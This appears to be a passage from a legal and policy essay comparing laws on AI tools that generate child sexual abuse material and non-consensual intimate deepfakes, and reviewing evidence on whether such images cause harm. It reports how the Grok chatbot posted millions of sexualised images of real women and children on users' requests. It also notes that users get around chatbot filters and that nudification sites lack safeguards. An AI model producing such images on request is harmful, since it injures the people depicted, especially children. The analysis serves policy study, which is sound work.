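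The word "dominant" makes this test harder to satisfy than the English one. Suppose somebody adapts a model mainly to produce lawful adult pornography but also to produce CSAM. An English prosecutor could still argue that the person adapted it for creating CSAM. Under Chaney's wording, the prosecutor would have to show that creating CSAM was the main purpose. A seller could exploit this by bundling the illegal function with several lawful ones.

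The bill also covers different acts from section 72. It would be an offence just to access a generator on somebody else's website, whereas a visitor to such a site might not count as possessing anything under English law. But the bill does not mention making, adapting or possessing a tool. A person who downloaded a general-purpose model and adapted it offline, using pictures he already had, would commit neither of the bill's offences. Both offences depend on the use of a carriage service, probably for constitutional reasons.

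The second proposed offence has no counterpart in the UK Act. It covers anyone who uses a carriage service to collect, scrape or distribute data, intending to train or create a technology whose sole or dominant purpose is to create child abuse material. It also carries up to 15 years in prison. The data need not be illegal, so someone who copied ordinary family photographs from social media with this intention would be guilty even if they never built anything. In England, the nearest charge would be attempting to make a generator, which requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and gathering pictures might not meet that test.

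An offence that starts so early depends almost entirely on proving what the accused intended. Messages or notes might prove it, but without them, a collection of lawful photographs looks the same whether its owner wants to train an abusive model, study face recognition or make a family album.

The bill keeps the existing Australian defences for police and intelligence officers and for conduct of "public benefit", with the same burden of proof, but it leaves out those for people who assist the online safety regulator and for developers of content filters. It also has no exception for a hosting company that unknowingly stores a generator, although the company's lack of knowledge could still prevent a conviction.

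Chaney's *Explanatory Memorandum and Statement of Compatibility with Human Rights* (2025) justifies the bill's limits on privacy, including in the family home, as necessary to protect children, public morals and public order. She argues that the material may victimise any real child it depicts, and that it "normalises criminal and abusive material". Part of the statement discusses "a new offence of generating" the material, but the bill contains no such offence. The privacy argument is therefore about images, and it does not explain why the law should reach someone who has only gathered data.

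| | Section 72 (England and Wales) | Section 99 (England and Wales) | Chaney bill (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden output | CSAM, including some drawings | Realistic intimate images of adults | Child abuse material |
| Test for the tool | "Made or adapted for use" in creating it | A reasonable person would consider it made or supplied for that use | "Sole or dominant purpose" is to create it |
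| Acts covered | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering | Making, adapting, supplying, offering | Downloading, accessing, supplying, enabling access, offering; collecting training data |
| Defence for ordinary suppliers | Did not know and had no cause to suspect | Took all reasonable steps against use without consent | None specific to suppliers |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years | 15 years |
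| Status | Not in force on 25 August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 | Presented in 2025 |

### US states: civil penalties instead of prison

California and Minnesota drafted their rules in two other ways, both relying on civil liability. California's Assembly Bill 621, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, expanded an existing right to sue over sexual deepfakes. Since January 2026, the person depicted has also been able to sue anyone who knowingly facilitates, or recklessly aids or abets, the creation or disclosure of such an image without consent.

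The California law has specific rules for businesses that keep a nudification site running, such as web hosts and payment processors. A business that receives evidence that it is serving a deepfake pornography service has 30 days to stop. After that, the law presumes that it is in violation. Public prosecutors can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, or $50,000 if the defendant acted with malice. A case against one of these suppliers therefore depends mainly on what it did after receiving the evidence, which is easier to prove than the purpose of a piece of software.

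Minnesota's Senate File 1119, as Senator Erin Maye Quade introduced it in 2025, had no purpose test. It would have barred anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" a picture with it. The bill defined this as altering or generating an image of an identifiable person to show an intimate body part that the original did not, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe the body part was that person's. The civil penalty was up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

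Under that wording, a general-purpose image editor and a dedicated nudification app would be subject to the same test: whether a user can nudify someone with it. Purpose would not matter, so a company could not escape the ban by adding lawful features. But the capability rule would then be close to a provider duty, since the developer of a general-purpose product could comply only by blocking the function. If people run the software on their own computers, the developer might be unable to do that after release.

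### Why act on the tool at all?

The simplest argument for a ban is scale. Police can seize a collection of images, but a person who still has the generator can replace them the same evening. The factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, an increase of 26,385 per cent, which implies that it had found 13 the year before. Those figures do not distinguish videos made with purpose-built generators from those made with other models, so we cannot use them to estimate how many videos a ban on such generators would prevent.

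An offender who has trained a model on pictures of a particular child can also delete the pictures and use the model to recreate them. If police then find only the model, a rule that covers only outputs may give them nothing to charge. Prosecutors might have argued that the Protection of Children Act covers model weights, since it extends to stored data "capable of conversion into a photograph". The government did not rely on that argument, and took the view that adapted models were legal until Parliament banned them.

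These models can injure real people even before anyone uses them again. The Internet Watch Foundation found an anonymous webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. Anyone who downloads one of these models can make new images of a child who has already been abused. US courts allowed bans on possessing real abuse images partly because the images prolong the injury to the child, and the same reasoning applies well to these models. It is the best ground for a possession offence, and it does not depend on any theory about what viewers may do later.

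A ban on supply also lets prosecutors act against a nudification service before they have found a victim. Under a consent-based offence, they can act only after someone has made, requested or shared an image, and by then the person depicted may have lost a job or left a school. The ban also covers suppliers who profit from the abuse but never look at a picture. Under the ordinary English rules on accomplices, prosecutors would have to prove that such a supplier intended to assist or encourage a customer's crime. Under section 99, the test is what a reasonable person would think the tool was for, and the supplier has the burden of proving precautions.

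Because the ban applies before any image is made, it will sometimes punish a person who would never have made one. Defenders of the ban can answer that a tool built for CSAM has practically no lawful use, so the person loses nothing of value by giving it up. That answer is weaker for tools that make adult images, because consenting people can use them too, which is why section 99 needs a defence that section 72 lacks.

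The case for banning a tool is sometimes no stronger than the case for banning what it produces. Section 72 covers generators of prohibited drawings as well as realistic images. A generator that was trained only on lawful drawings and can produce only cartoons of imaginary children does not prolong a real child's injury or hide evidence of abuse, so the case for banning it rests on the same disputed claims about indirect harm as the case for banning the cartoons. In the US, *Anderegg* protects keeping obscene virtual images at home, so a defendant could also argue that the state may not ban the means of making what he is entitled to keep. That argument would succeed only if *Stanley* also protects private production, which the Seventh Circuit left undecided.

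## The case for making providers prevent forbidden outputs

Bans on purpose-built generators would probably not have covered Grok, the general-purpose chatbot behind one of the largest known bursts of AI-generated sexual images. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which in early 2026 also owned the social network X. Users could ask Grok's public account on X to alter a picture, and it would post the result for anyone to see. A provider duty suits general-purpose products like Grok because the duty depends on the company's precautions rather than on what the product is for.

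### The Grok episode

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture of himself that Grok had generated, and use of the feature rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date. Many of the later images were responses to requests to sexualise photographs of women and children.

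The newspaper estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. Its journalists collected 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. They used one AI model to find the images that showed women and another to judge whether those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They put the share at 41 per cent or more, which they called conservative.

The better-known estimate of three million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group then applied that share to all 4.6 million images. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images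 of children, which gave an estimate of about 23,000. Because that estimate rests on so few images, chance alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

The three million figure depends much more on how the group defined a sexualized image than on chance. The group counted any image of a person in revealing clothing, including swimwear. It did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the images may therefore show consenting users or people who do not exist. Others tend to omit these limits when they repeat the figure. For example, the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, refers to "3 million sexualized deepfake images", as if every one were a fake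 of a real person.

Even the lower estimate is very large. Conger and colleagues point out that one of the biggest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose, because many of Grok's images were milder, but it shows how much a popular general-purpose product can add.

X limited image generation on its network to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and the number of images fell significantly. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. These limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private as of 22 January. Of the 101 images of children in the sample, 29 were still accessible on X on 15 January, and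 images from deleted posts could still be opened through their direct URLs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. Malaysia and other countries banned Grok, and some lifted their bans after the company added safety measures. By July, the European Commission, the UK's data protection and online safety regulators and Ireland's data protection regulator had opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026).

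The episode also influenced legislation. Members of the European Parliament started the push for an EU ban on nudification tools, but Grok drew more public attention to the problem than any small website had, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). The Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on a text on 7 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*), and the Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

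### What the EU ban covers

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, added two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

Point (ba) concerns systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) concerns systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. It makes an exception where national law gives a person a right to handle the material. Consent is irrelevant under point (bb). The regulation's recitals, which explain its aims, treat even wholly synthetic material as a threat to children.

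Both points forbid placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. A separate paragraph limits the ban to three situations. Two concern the *provider*, the person or company that puts the system on the market or into service, and one concerns the *deployer*, who uses it.

| Route to liability | Who is liable | What makes it a breach | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
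| Intended purpose | Provider | The system is meant to produce the forbidden material | A website that sells fake nudes of the customer's colleagues |
| Missing safeguards | Provider | The material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards | A chatbot that will edit any uploaded photograph and has no filter |
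| Use for the purpose | Deployer | The deployer uses the system in order to produce the material | A gossip site that gets round an image editor's filter to fake a nude of an actor |

The second route was written for products like Grok. "Foreseeable" means a provider cannot excuse an obvious misuse by saying it was unexpected. "Reproducible" suggests that a single anomalous output is not enough. The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the output, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. A company that launched with good filters could therefore break the ban later by ignoring a well-known way to bypass them.

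The recitals list possible safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. That is a softer standard than reliable prevention, and the difference matters for large services. If a service receives ten million attempts a month to produce forbidden images, a filter that fails only once in 100,000 attempts would still let through 100 images a month, and 100 people might each have a complaint.

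Under the third route, it is doubtful whether the ban applies to someone who fakes a picture of a neighbour at home. Stanciuc writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for the forbidden purpose, but the AI Act generally exempts people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional reasons. A regulator might answer that abusing another person is not a purely personal activity. National criminal law, which the regulation leaves in place, may apply in any case.

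Several limits protect lawful uses. Developers may still build the ability to generate such images, because the ban applies only when they put a system on the market or into service. Medical and clothing try-on applications are lawful if they expose no intimate parts or the person has consented. Brightening an existing intimate picture does not count as manipulation. A deployer who produces forbidden material by accident does not break the ban. For CSAM, the recitals also give legitimate safety testing as an example of what national law may permit, which addresses the problem researchers face in the US.

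The ban in point (ba) covers only exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and the recitals exclude partial nudity that reveals neither. Many of the images in the Grok estimates showed people in swimwear or underwear, so a large share of the output that made the ban urgent would probably fall outside it. X's rule of 14 January, which forbids edits that put real people in revealing clothing, goes further than the law.

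### Fines, guidelines and the first day

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small firm that only sells fake nudes and has a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, while companies like Google and xAI face the largest penalties.

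National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement. People can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the first day of the ban, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps from spreading through their services.

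The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban at the same time and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore have to comply for at least five weeks before they can read the final version, which will not bind the courts. Paul Weiss had advised companies in July to focus on filtering training data, screening requests and results, and moderating content.

An audit from the first day of the EU's ban shows how hard it is to judge safeguards from outside. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that the tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be offline. The sites' main precaution was to have users tick a box or dismiss a warning about consent,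 which records only what the user claims. Under the recitals, a system made for intimate images should collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

To avoid abusing anyone, the auditors uploaded a realistic picture of a person who did not exist. No site rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude result for free. This is strong evidence that the sites ask for no proof of consent, but it does not quite prove a breach, because point (ba) protects only identifiable people. A site could claim that it would have recognised and refused a picture of a real person. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full access to how these services process uploads or a legal safe harbour for tests with photographs donated by volunteers.

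### Chatbots and removal in the UK and US

British law has been slower to cover chatbots. The Online Safety Act 2023 imposes duties on user-to-user services, such as social networks, and on search services. Ofcom has confirmed that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and does not generate pornographic content. A company that runs both a chatbot and a social network can therefore have different duties depending on where an image appears. If the chatbot posts a picture on the network, the network's duties apply, but the company may owe fewer duties for a picture in a private chat. The Act does cover chatbots that generate pornography, but its rules for pornography providers mainly aim to keep children out, which does not protect an adult whose face a user has uploaded.

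The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers close this gap through regulations that amend the 2023 Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of "AI services" to commit certain serious offences. In June 2026, Osborne Clarke described this as groundwork, because a chatbot company owes no new duty until ministers use the power. The 2026 Act also adds creating and requesting a purported intimate image to the list of "priority offences", so services that the 2023 Act already regulates must work to prevent such content from appearing, as well as remove it once they know of it.

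Removal duties begin later, when someone reports an image that is already online. In the UK, a user-to-user service has 48 hours to take down a reported intimate image, and a search service has the same time to stop showing it in results. Ministers can appoint "trusted flaggers" to make reports and set up a register of known images that services must block, with penalties of up to £3 million. A company that fails to comply with an Ofcom order to remove an image commits a crime. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act also sets a 48-hour limit. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief about fake sexual images of European politicians, says EU law requires platforms to act on illegal content but gives them no fixed deadline.

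A removal deadline gives a victim something definite to demand, and a platform can meet it without judging what a model might do. But the victim has to find the image first, and other people may have copied it by then. There may also be no image to remove. Researchers for the policy brief searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. They found manipulated images actively hosted for only eight. For 22 members, they found pages that placed links to AI generators beside the politician's biography or portrait, encouraging visitors to make a fake image. Shultz and colleagues therefore want the EU to act earlier, by fully enforcing its ban and giving app stores, payment firms and web hosts duties of their own.

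### Australia's Digital Duty of Care

Australia's parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill on 25 November 2026, after the government reached a deal with the Greens. Online service providers will have a broad duty to take measures to keep their users safe, with penalties of up to 5 per cent of global revenue for failing to do so. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, also gains the power to remove "nudify" apps and content, according to *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026). The law is also intended to let people sue social media companies whose design or operation harms them. Low-risk small businesses are exempt.

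The power over nudification apps lets the regulator act against a particular app or image, whereas the duty of care requires companies to assess and reduce risks in advance. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses removal notices for "fake nude material" alongside the bill's other take-down powers, separately from the duty of care. The committee also examined which online services the duty covers. This matters to AI companies because a duty designed for social networks fits a chatbot that posts in public better than one that answers a single user in private.

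Parliament's approach to nudification tools is also milder than Kate Chaney's 2025 bill, which would have imprisoned people for downloading or supplying a tool that generates child abuse material. The new power lets an official remove an app from public access without proving what its makers or users intended.

### Why the provider is the right party to regulate

When a model runs on a company's own computers, only the company can observe every image the model produces. The victim usually learns of an image afterwards, if at all, and the police see it later still. The company can refuse a request, block a result, and compare millions of requests to find the tricks that get past its filters. Scholars of law and economics argue that liability should fall on the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, which they call the "cheapest cost avoider". For a hosted image generator, that party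 is nearly always the provider.

A fix by the provider also works for all users at once. After X changed two settings in January 2026, Grok's public account produced fewer images, even though the police had not identified the users who asked for them. Conduct rules cannot do this, since prosecuting even one case for every thousand images in the lower estimate would take 1,800 trials. Many users would also be poor targets for criminal law because, as Köver notes, the tools are now so simple that even children can use them. Refusing a teenager's request prevents the harm without giving the teenager a criminal record.

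Another argument is that it is fair to hold the company responsible, because it decides when to release a feature and how to promote it, and it benefits from the use that follows. While the images were spreading, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, though he did not mention the images. Before the public outcry, the company had too little reason to hold the feature back until it was safe. A fine of 7 per cent of turnover provides a stronger reason, and would also push a company to fix its app and website along with its public account.

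These arguments assume that the provider controls the model, but the publisher of an open-weight model gives up that control. Mantzarlis found that at least two nudification sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The EU regulation allows for this loss of control by judging a provider's corrective measures in light of how it released the system. According to Köver, anyone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards becomes responsible for the modified system. She also reports a warning from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would cripple research and leave the market to a few large companies. The EU's compromise seems sensible, but it places the weakest duty on providers of the models that are easiest to misuse in private.

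Control also reduces privacy. A provider can detect abuse only by inspecting what people ask for, and people tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read. The EU recitals require providers to follow data protection law when they track misuse, but do not specify how much inspection is reasonable. Automatic filters intrude less than human reviewers or stored logs, but are easier to fool. Köver notes that users can get around OpenAI's and Google's existing blocks.

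### Why such a law mixes kinds of rule

A law that requires providers to prevent forbidden outputs must also define those outputs. The EU ban takes its definitions from older law. It uses a definition of forbidden content for children, like the output rules in the UK and Australia, and consent for adults, like the offences of making and sharing fakes. Any disagreement about those definitions is therefore also a disagreement about what providers should have to prevent. For example, if a wholly virtual image should be lawful, it is hard to justify fining a company for failing to block it.

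Of the three routes to liability, the first is a capability rule with a purpose test, close to section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The second combines several tests. An authority has to look at what the system can produce, how easily a user can make it do so, and what the company has done to stop it. The third is a conduct rule for deployers.

As a result, the same model can be lawful in one product and unlawful in another. Two companies might build image editors on identical weights, one with effective filters and one without, and only the second would break the ban. A product's legal status can also change when its model does not, for example if the company switches off a filter. Under a pure output rule, the illegal image would itself prove a violation, but under this ban it is only evidence that the safeguards may have failed. A pure capability rule, with no safeguards test,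 would prohibit both products because both contain a model able to produce the image.

This flexibility lets the law cover a general-purpose product without banning it, but it also makes a breach harder to recognise. Critics object that companies cannot know in advance which safeguards will be enough. A court can compare a picture with a statutory definition, but to decide whether safeguards were reasonable and adequate, it needs test results, failure rates and some idea of what competitors achieve. The company under investigation holds most of that information.

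## Does an image with no real victim cause harm?

Supporters of a ban on wholly virtual images claim that such images lead viewers to abuse children, that abusers use them to groom victims, and that image models depend on records of real abuse. Some opponents claim that virtual images protect children by giving people a substitute for abuse. These are all causal claims, and evidence for one does little to support another. Philosophers have also raised objections to the images that would hold even if nobody proved a causal claim.

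### Does viewing lead to offending?

The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the sentencing guidelines for federal judges, reviewed the research for Congress in 2012. It found some correlation between viewing child pornography and committing other sex offences, but most of the research suggested that viewing does not cause people to commit them unless other risk factors are present, mainly deviant sexual beliefs and antisocial tendencies. The commission's 2021 report, *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography*, repeats that conclusion and adds data on 1,340 people sentenced in fiscal year 2019 for possessing, receiving or distributing the material.

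Estimates of how many such offenders have also abused a child run from 1 per cent to 85 per cent, largely because researchers counted different things:

| People studied | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 231 offenders in Switzerland | Earlier convictions for hands-on sex offences | 1% |
| 318 offenders in New Zealand, 1993–2007 | Criminal histories that include a sexual offence against someone under 16 | About 10% |
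| Online offenders in 24 pooled studies | Contact offences in official records | About 12% |
| Online offenders in the same pooled studies | Contact offences the offenders admitted | About 50% |
| 1,340 US federal offenders, 2019 | Contact offences against a minor in court documents, including allegations | 29% |
| 155 US federal prisoners in treatment, 2002–05 | Hands-on offences the men disclosed | 85% |

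Official records miss unreported abuse. Men in treatment may disclose more than they would tell the police, though some may also exaggerate to satisfy their therapists. The true figure for convicted offenders is probably well above the Swiss one, but the studies don't allow a more precise estimate.

In its 2021 report, the U.S. Sentencing Commission found that 48 per cent of the offenders had engaged in other "aggravating" sexual conduct, up from 35 per cent in 2010. But that category includes earlier child pornography offences and approaches to undercover officers posing as children. Even the 29 per cent for contact offences includes attempts to meet a child who did not exist. Only 11 per cent of the offenders had a conviction for a contact offence against a minor.

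None of these figures gives the risk that a viewer will become an abuser, because every study began with people the authorities had already caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people view such images and 2,000 of them abuse children. Police catch one in ten of the abusers, because a child's complaint leads them to the computer, but only one in 500 of the other viewers. If everyone caught is convicted, the convicted group contains 200 abusers and 196 other viewers. About half of that group are abusers, compared with 2 per cent of all viewers.

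The order of events is also unclear. The Commission recorded abuse that happened before or during the image offence, so some of these men may have abused a child before they looked at an image. A sexual interest in children could also lead a person both to view images and to commit abuse, in which case taking away the images might not prevent the abuse.

Some researchers have looked for causes by comparing groups of offenders. One study in the 2012 review compared people convicted only over images, people who had abused children but had no known image offence, and people who had done both. A history of non-sexual antisocial behaviour, from childhood onwards, accounted for much of the difference between the first group and the other two. Another study found that deviant fantasies were associated with sexual offending among people with highly antisocial personalities. The study could not establish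 whether the fantasies encouraged the acts, replayed earlier ones or came from the same underlying drive.

A narrower claim holds up better than the general one. Neil Malamuth and Mark Huppin, quoted in the 2012 review, suggest that the material can strengthen existing tendencies and produce "tipping-point effects" in people who have other risk factors. Research on known sex offenders is consistent with this idea. High-risk offenders reoffended more if they used pornography more often, or if they used violent material or material involving children. Frequency of use did not predict reoffending among low-risk offenders. But the same pattern would appear if the most dangerous men sought out the most material.

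Opponents of bans can cite the Commission's study of 1,093 offenders, which followed them for three years after they left prison or began probation in 2015. Police arrested 47 of them, or 4.3 per cent, for a new sex offence, including 14 for one that involved contact. The Commission calls its figures conservative because so much child abuse goes unreported. They are also poor evidence about the effect of viewing, because courts had imposed long periods of supervision on most of these people and nobody recorded whether they had gone back to the images.

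All of this research is also less informative about virtual images, because the people it studied were convicted almost entirely over recordings of real children. Someone who deliberately watches a real child being abused has already accepted that child's suffering, while someone who looks only at invented images may be trying to avoid such suffering or may be on the way to watching real abuse. Neither the 2012 nor the 2021 report separates these two groups.

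### Could virtual images take the place of abuse?

Substitution can mean that virtual images displace real ones from the market, as the US Supreme Court supposed in *Free Speech Coalition*, or that viewing an image takes the place of abusing a child.

There is almost no evidence for or against the market version. In 2012 the Commission found no research on whether punishment had affected the market since the arrival of the internet, and doubted that such research was possible. It did find that the typical offender used free file-sharing networks and made no money. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's picture of producers choosing the cheaper method, since a cheap substitute has no price advantage over something people already get for free.

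Private trading groups are different because members use new images to trade. The Commission cites offenders who abused children to have something to trade. A convincing fake might let a member trade without hurting anyone. Or the group might demand proof that an image is real, which would make a new recording of abuse more valuable than before.

The best-known evidence for the second version comes from the Czech Republic. Communist Czechoslovakia banned all pornography. After the regime fell in 1989, pornography became easy to buy, and for almost two decades possessing child pornography was not a crime. Police recorded markedly fewer cases of child sexual abuse after 1989 than before. Reported rapes rose briefly and then returned to their earlier level, while robberies and non-sexual murders increased sharply. Denmark and Japan also saw lower rates of reported child abuse when such material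 was freely available. Supporters of the substitution theory infer that some potential abusers used pornography instead, and suggest that artificial images could serve the same purpose without harming a child.

The Czech figures are weak support for that conclusion. Reported child abuse had been falling since the early 1970s, so the average for the later period would probably have been lower even if nothing had changed in 1989. Reports also rose again, peaking in 1995 and 1998. Defenders of the theory attribute that rise to a government campaign against child prostitution. They may be right, but changes in policing might then also explain the falls.

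Nobody measured how much child pornography Czechs viewed. The available figures are for sales of pornographic magazines in general and for internet connections, which only 30 per cent of households had by 2007. The country's government and economy also changed in the same few years, and attitudes to sexual crime became more open. National totals cannot show that the people who viewed the images were the ones who refrained from abuse.

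The U.S. Sentencing Commission thought it unlikely that, for the vast majority of offenders, viewing the images reduces the risk that they will abuse a child. It relied partly on Malamuth and Huppin, who point out that extensive research on other kinds of media has not supported the idea of a harmless outlet. Some offenders said they used images to keep themselves from abusing a child, but the Commission noted that these offenders were less likely to accept responsibility for what they had done. That is a reason to distrust their account, but it does not show that it is false. Researchers interviewing convicted offenders would also rarely meet a person for whom substitution had worked, since he might never have come to anyone's attention.

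The images could satisfy some people and encourage others, in which case national statistics would show only the net effect. According to *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography* (Moen and Sterri, 2018), about 2 per cent of adults are primarily sexually attracted to children. In a group that large, a change in behaviour too small for existing studies to detect could still mean many more or many fewer abused children.

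### Grooming

The grooming claim is the easiest to believe because it requires no theory about the viewer's mind. An abuser shows a child sexual pictures to make abuse seem normal, and the child is unlikely to ask whether they are real. The 2012 review accepts that some offenders use child pornography this way.

It is less clear how often this happens. In the 2021 data, 93 of the 1,340 offenders, or 6.9 per cent, had sent pornography to minors. The count includes adult pornography, the offenders' sexual pictures of themselves, and material sent to police officers posing as children. It therefore shows that offenders send sexual material to children, but not that images of children work better for this purpose than pictures adults can legally own.

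A conduct rule against showing sexual material to a child covers every kind of picture an abuser might use, and US law already has one. A possession ban adds protection only if police can act on it before the abuser approaches a child. That is an advantage in some cases, but the ban also punishes owners who would never have shown the images to anyone.

### Abuse images in training data

Generative AI has added a harm that courts could not have considered in 2002. An image may show no real person but come from a model trained partly on photographs of real abuse.

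*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to web images, parts of which developers had used to train the Stable Diffusion models. Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, compared the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material and used automated classifiers to look for more. The search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties confirmed 1,008 (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, 2023). The researchers examined about 32 million entries, under 1 per cent of the list, and called the confirmed number "a significant undercount" (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023).

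The finding shows that the dataset linked to records of real abuse, but not that image models need such records. According to the study, as quoted by 404 Media, a model can combine what it has learned about sexual activity and about children, so the abuse images may not have drastically changed what the models could do. The researchers still thought the images had some influence, and were particularly concerned about repeated copies of the same picture, which can reinforce a particular victim's likeness.

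It is also uncertain how many of the images any given model learned from. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, withdrew it after the study. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports that LAION published a new version in 2024 with thousands of links removed. Removing the links does not affect the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had already trained.

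The link to real victims is stronger when offenders deliberately adapt a model to generate images of them, as with the models the Internet Watch Foundation found. The harm to these victims supports rules for people who assemble the training data and for people who build or share the models. It is a weaker argument for banning the resulting images, because the same ban would cover hand drawings and images from models trained without any victim's pictures, even when they are not based on a real victim.

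### Reasons that need no causal evidence

Soon after the Supreme Court's 2002 decision, the philosopher Levy argued in *Virtual child pornography* (2002) that the images were harmful even though the evidence of harm to children was "at best, inconclusive". Levy argued that sexual images of children, whether real or virtual, necessarily eroticise inequality and so contribute to the subordination of women in a sexist society. The argument belongs to a feminist tradition that includes the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex Markets*, MacKinnon held that eroticising inequality is part of masculinity as a social role.

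A common objection is that Levy's argument gives the wrong reason. Most people who are appalled by such an image are thinking about what it shows happening to a child, and its effect on the position of women seems beside the point. The argument also applies to a lot of lawful adult pornography, which makes inequality exciting too. The word "contributes" is also ambiguous. If it means that the images change how men treat women, Levy needs causal evidence. If it means that the images are themselves a small part of an unequal culture, he doesn't need that evidence, but a picture that one person keeps on a home computer is then a very small part, which may be enough to condemn the picture but is a weak reason to send someone to prison.

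*Legal moralism* is the view that the state may punish conduct because it is immoral, even if it harms nobody. Its best-known defender, the English judge Patrick Devlin, argued in the 1950s and 1960s that a society depends on shared moral beliefs and may use criminal law to protect them. This argument leads more directly to an output rule than the others here. The English ban on "grossly offensive" or "disgusting" images and the Australian test of what offends reasonable people are both compatible with legal moralism.

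The philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that Devlin had offered no evidence that a society falls apart when it tolerates private immorality. A moralist can drop that prediction and say that serious wrongs deserve punishment regardless. It is then hard to say where punishment should stop, because majorities have felt the same disgust at homosexuality and interracial marriage. A moralist can fairly answer that those majorities were mistaken, while the abuse of children really is wrong. Everyone agrees about the abuse, but the dispute is over whether an invented picture of it is wrong enough to punish, and disgust at the abuse does not settle that. Devlin himself thought that the law should respect privacy as far as possible.

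John Stuart Mill's *harm principle* states that the only good reason to use force against people is to prevent harm to others. Civil libertarians often cite it against bans on virtual images, but a possession ban could satisfy the principle if the images created a large enough risk of harm. The state can punish drunk drivers who arrive home safely, for example, because driving drunk creates a serious risk. However, we know less about how virtual images affect viewers than about how alcohol affects driving, and any harm would also depend on the viewer's later decision to commit a separate crime, which the law can punish directly.

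Under Mill's harm principle, the disgust people feel on learning that someone else owns such a picture does not count as harm. Some of his successors would let the law prevent serious offence as well as harm. That would justify rules against displaying the images or sending them to people who do not want them, but it is a weak reason to ban files that nobody else sees.

### The gamer's dilemma

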